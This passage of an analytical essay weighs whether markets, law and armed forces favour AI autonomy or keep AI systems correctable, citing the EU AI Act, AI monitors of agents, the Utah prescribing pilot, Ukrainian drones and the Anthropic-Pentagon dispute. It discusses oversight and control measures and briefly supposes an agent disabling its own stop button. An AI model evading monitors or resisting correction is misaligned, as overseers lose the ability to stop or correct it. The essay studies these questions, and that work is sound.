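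Boudry and Friederich cite aviation as a case where competition rewards safety. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Passengers care about crashes, and investigators can usually establish what went wrong. But an AI that gives thousands of people slightly bad financial advice may leave nobody with a loss large enough to sue over. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has far more uses than aircraft or reactors and that engineers understand its workings less well.

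The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to take decades to spread, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organizations have to test it, change how they work and satisfy regulators. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor think poorly controlled AI will often make too many errors to be worth buying, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. Companies can do this without approving every step, by limiting a system's permissions, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when something looks wrong. Under their forecast, AI could still have a great deal of autonomy, as long as people can correct it.

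Critics object that AI doesn't need new buildings. Professionals can start using a chatbot without waiting for their employer to reorganize, and a company can add an agent to software it already runs. The calculation above also suggests that if errors become rare enough, the commercial reason for review disappears except where errors cost the most, and that slow adoption only delays this.

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a bounded task, budget and deadline. To plan a factory, one service might draft designs, another estimate costs and a third look for faults, and managers would choose among the results. Bounded tasks limit the damage an error can do and make the work easier to check. A buyer can also replace one service and keep the others.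 Boudry quotes Drexler's more recent description of systems in which dozens of models perform brief tasks with "no persistent, unified entity" coordinating them.

The main objection to Drexler's scheme is that customers want finished factories, so someone will connect the services and let software choose among the designs, much as Tallinn's "master" program would turn a tool into an agent. A single system trained on the whole job may also outperform a collection of separate services. The scheme shows that highly capable AI needn't be one agent with lasting goals, but it gives buyers no reason to keep making the choices themselves once software makes them better or faster.

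### What European law requires

Regulators can require oversight even where it is unprofitable. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or help run critical infrastructure. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a button or similar procedure. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

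Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But a system that helps balance a power grid could make thousands of adjustments without approval for each one, if a qualified operator could understand, override and stop it. The law thus leaves companies fairly free to increase autonomy but requires something close to corrigibility, so an agent that disabled its own stop button would plainly violate it.

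These duties don't apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27. It postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, *The National Law Review* reported that month. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as elevators. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. Critch's scenario includes regulators who relax their rules to keep business from leaving, and concern about Europe's competitiveness was one reason for the delay. But legislators kept the oversight duty itself, so the delay is only mild evidence for his view.

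### Choosing deference against the pressure

Others doubt that customers, courts and existing laws will be enough to keep AI deferential, and want developers and governments to choose safer designs deliberately. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would answer questions without having goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Language models learn partly by imitating people, who sometimes lie or pursue their own interests. A Scientist AI would instead treat what people write as evidence to explain, and would consider the possibility that the writer was lying.

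The Scientist AI could also supervise agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm, and allowing the action only if that probability was below a set limit. This check could run at machine speed, which would remove much of the delay that Gwern expects to drive human reviewers out. It would still use computing power and block some profitable actions, so a rival could gain by leaving it out, and nothing in the design prevents that. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea away from commercial pressure, and he looks to regulation and international agreements to restrain everyone else.

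In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre offers a plan for that restraint. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He wants governments to prevent the development of AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and to encourage "tool AI" that does not combine all three. His category of tool AI is broader than Karnofsky's and could include a self-driving car, which acts without approval but can only drive.

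Aguirre would cap the computation that developers may use to train and run a model, limiting training to 10²⁷ operations. He would also impose strict liability, under which a victim needn't prove negligence, on companies whose systems combine all three properties. Those companies could then no longer save money by leaving others to bear the losses their systems cause. Safer designs would face lighter rules. Because only a few firms can make the most advanced chips, governments could require hardware security features that reveal or block forbidden uses. The cap would need to fall over time, however, since better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with less computation.

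Liability in one country does little to restrain a rival government. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the same institute, argued in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the United States and China would each have a selfish reason to hold back, because a government that builds AI it can't control loses power to the AI. Each could therefore impose safety standards on its own companies without waiting for a treaty, then press other countries to do the same. The two could still compete to build better tools.

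This argument works only if governments believe they would lose control of a powerful agent. A government that trusted its engineers to keep one obedient might see a rival's restraint as a chance to get ahead. The argument is also weaker if the damage would cross borders, since a country that held back would still suffer when another country's AI escaped. Its leaders would want proof that their rivals were holding back too, which is why Aguirre's plan relies heavily on chips that inspectors can verify.

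## Evidence from companies and armed forces

### From chatbots to agents

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only answer its users. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by moving the cursor and typing, and that December Google presented Gemini 2.0 as a model "for the agentic era". In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. The same month, OpenAI launched Operator, which could shop and fill in forms on websites but needed the user's approval before placing an order. All three companies now sell coding agents that can work for hours on their own.

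Usage data are better evidence of what customers want than product launches, which show what companies hope to sell. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people used its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This suggests that customers want both autonomy and corrigibility, although the people who kept using the agent may have been more trusting from the start.

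Anthropic also found that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission. In March 2026 it introduced a mode in which another AI model screens the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. The screening model replaces the human approver and checks the agent much as Bengio proposed that his Scientist AI should.

People remain more involved in Google's own engineering. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). Google has early access to its own models and strong reasons to save its engineers' time, so the figure is good evidence that people still add something. It doesn't show that they approve every step, because an engineer who redirects an agent once in an afternoon has also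 steered the change.

### A pilot in Utah and a ban in California

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so most mistakes should be easy to fix.

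The schedule gives the AI more autonomy as evidence accumulates, but 500 patients is a small sample. If the physician found no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and after 500 patients with no serious errors it could be as high as about 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for acne cream but would be alarming for heart drugs. The AI's corrigibility changes less than its autonomy, because the physician can still reverse a prescription and the state can end the pilot.

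On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, where it had previously allowed them, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that Waymo's cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

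California restricted Waymo's service, despite its good safety record, because its cars hadn't responded properly to closures and police. The car that tried to pass the patrol probably misread the scene rather than defied anyone, but Waymo still lost access to the freeways. This is one of the clearest cases so far of a regulator penalizing a company because its product didn't defer.

Some economists think markets reward companies too much for replacing people. Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that workers lose bargaining power when machines can replace them, so owners may profit from replacing them even when machines that assisted them would create more value overall. Taxes add to this incentive. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labor at more than 25% but equipment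 and software at about 5%. A company might therefore replace a human reviewer with a program that does the job slightly worse. These incentives favor autonomy, but they don't give companies a reason to buy software that resists correction.

### Flash wars

Armies face enemies trying to destroy them, so the pressure to act quickly should be stronger in war than in business. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, warned in *Army of None* (2018) that this pressure could lead to a "flash war".

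His analogy is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another's orders and the Dow Jones briefly lost nearly 1,000 points. Prices largely recovered within half an hour, and American exchanges later expanded their circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast. Rival armies have no shared authority that could impose a pause. Suppose one country's patrol drones misread a foreign ship's turn as the start of an attack and fire. The ship's defenses fire back automatically, the drones' control software classifies this as confirmation of an attack and sends more drones, and the two countries are fighting before any officer on either side understands why.

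In a flash war, every weapon could be following its orders and might stop immediately on command, but the command could come too late. The scenario is therefore an argument about autonomy, but it shows that autonomy can make corrigibility useless in practice.

No flash war has happened, and generals have good reasons to avoid starting a war by accident. Many navies have long used guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can switch them off. They accept this because nobody could approve each shot in time and the gun only defends one ship against a narrow class of targets. The risk of accidental war grows if armies also let weapons that roam and attack fire without approval for each shot.

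### Drones that finish the attack

In Ukraine, the pressure for autonomy has come from jamming. Most attack drones need a radio link to a pilot, and each army jams the other's links. A pilot who has flown a drone for several kilometers may lose control just before it hits. Ukrainian companies responded with cheap modules that let the drone finish the attack itself.

The pilot still finds the target and selects it on a video feed. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone toward it, even if the pilot loses the link. RBC-Ukraine reported that a module called TFL-1 does this over the last 400 to 500 meters. Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a recording in which a drone's signal repeatedly drops out. The display shows the drone waiting for someone to confirm the target, and the drone locks on only afterward.

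Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. A unit would then need fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten. But results in combat can fall well short of this. TFL-1, an AI module that costs less than $100, hit its target in all ten trial launches, while one brigade reported a hit rate of about 50% in its first 20 combat uses, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. With so few uses, the true rate could easily be 30% or 70%. Even 30% would exceed Bondar's estimate for drones without autonomous navigation.

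Trench Art reports that Ukrainian units widely adopted AI guidance on short-range drones in 2025 and then on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. This is probably the best evidence from any field that competition rewards autonomy, because units that depend on a continuous link lose more drones for each hit. However, the same pressure also led both armies to fly drones that keep the pilot in control through a thin fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, although the cable limits where the drones can go.

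A person chooses the target and the guidance module takes over the steering, but if the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour takes about 18 seconds to cover 500 meters, which is long enough for a soldier to surrender or a civilian to walk into view. The drone is unable to receive a correction rather than resisting one, and an artillery crew can't recall a shell either.

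Commanders want to automate more than the last few hundred meters of a drone strike. *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that a strike takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. It concludes that nobody has fielded a drone that handles a whole mission by itself, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. CSIS also describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. A year earlier, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically didn't find, select and attack targets without help.

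### What American policy requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires the department to design such weapons so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

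A commander might satisfy that phrase without a human in the loop by choosing the area, the hours and the kinds of vehicle that a weapon may attack, then launching it and letting it pick the targets. Lawfare notes that the directive only sends more autonomous weapons through an extra review, though many people, including some in the Pentagon, wrongly think it bans certain weapons. The directive is stricter about correction. According to the summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, people must be able to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways. Like the EU's oversight duty, the directive allows autonomy but requires a way to stop the system.

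On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline fell in early September (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). In late July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described the update as still pending. The 2023 version applies until a new one replaces it.

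Trump's memo orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which favors autonomy, but also to make sure that the AI they adopt is "steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which is close to corrigibility.

Senators want similar guarantees in law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would require autonomous weapons to allow supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of how they chose targets. The draft also forbids AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Only the nuclear clause categorically reserves a decision for people,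 while the other safeguards mainly protect their ability to supervise and correct the weapons.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that a provision from Senator Mark Kelly would write the 2023 directive into law and in effect override Trump's rewrite. The committee vote was 18 to 9, but both chambers would have to accept the provision for it to become binding.

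The Pentagon is reorganizing around unmanned weapons. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command is supposed to be ready for initial operations by October 1, 2027, though it needs authorization from Congress. According to CSIS, the existing group for autonomous warfare began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for the group in 2027. This funding shows strong demand for drones, but many drones have human pilots, so it's weaker evidence of demand for weapons that choose their own targets.

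### Soldiers' doubts about removing people

Ray Ramos commanded a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, with snipers, radio intercepts and a machine-gun team all pointing to the same place, he gave permission to fire. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that software might have detected the contradiction but should not have made the decision, because fighting at close range requires people to judge intentions from context. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where fewer things could cause errors. His case about autonomy and Ukraine's narrow use of it both suggest that armies will remove people much sooner from some kinds of fighting than from others.

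An army can keep people in the process and still lose much of the benefit of their judgment when its software is fast, as one account of a 2026 missile strike suggests. At the start of the American war with Iran that year, a missile struck a school and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. The school had stopped being part of a military compound by 2016. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported that the technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed old information in Maven, software that evaluates targets for the US military, and the officials responsible for it. He argued that people had failed to update a database and had built a system fast enough to make the mistake deadly.

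### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon began requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, including blacklisting it as a supply chain risk.

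Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine were vital and that fully autonomous ones might someday be needed, but that current models weren't reliable enough for these. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. It said that the agreement also restricted how its models could be used to direct autonomous weapons, though it tied this restriction to what law and Pentagon policy already required.

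A federal judge in California blocked the measures against Anthropic in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related blacklisting. The dispute continued into June, when The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* connected it to a clause in Trump's memo. The clause orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

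The dispute bears on autonomy because a powerful customer punished a supplier for insisting on a limit, and a rival quickly won business. Selection against restraint would look like this, although one case can't show whether other suppliers will give in. The dispute also bears on corrigibility, because the two sides disagreed about who should be able to correct a weapon, though neither wanted one that resists correction. Under the memo's clause, a model could obey every commander while its developer, who may understand its faults best, could not withdraw it or make major changes without permission.

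### China and the UN talks

Chinese military writers use the term "intelligentized warfare" for war in which AI shapes how forces sense, decide and fight. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some of them expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. This extends Gwern's argument for autonomy to war. But the Chinese army belongs to the Communist Party, which insists on absolute command over it, so an uncontrollable weapon would threaten the Party as well as the enemy. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), the researcher Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese articles and found that many experts doubted AI was trustworthy enough for the battlefield.

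In papers for the UN talks, China's diplomats defined the weapons they proposed to ban as those that, among other features, operate without human intervention throughout and can't be stopped once started. The definition covers both autonomy and corrigibility, but the ban would be very narrow, because a weapon that chose and attacked its own targets would not be banned if it had a working off switch.

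The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has proposed stricter rules since 2021. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't adequately predict. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against military objects such as tanks, within limits on area, duration and scale, and with a person able to intervene and switch the weapon off in time. The bans restrict autonomy directly, and the supervision rule requires something like corrigibility.

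Governments are reluctant to accept such limits alone. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defense minister, has described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every country might be safer if all held back, but each fears that a less scrupulous enemy won't. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that the United States and China declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI in 2026.

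The same fear was present at a conference in Geneva that November. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 member states of a UN convention on conventional weapons couldn't agree to negotiate a binding ban. Early in the week, a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the two countries weakened the text over several days. At about two on the final morning, delegates were still considering a promise to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and they were removed by half past three.

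The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that this left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. Max Tegmark, who had argued that great powers would restrain themselves out of self-interest, called it an "empty agreement". The outcome is good evidence that major military powers don't want outsiders to limit their weapons' autonomy, but it is not evidence that they want weapons that disobey. Only five months earlier, the United States had ordered its own agencies to buy controllable AI.
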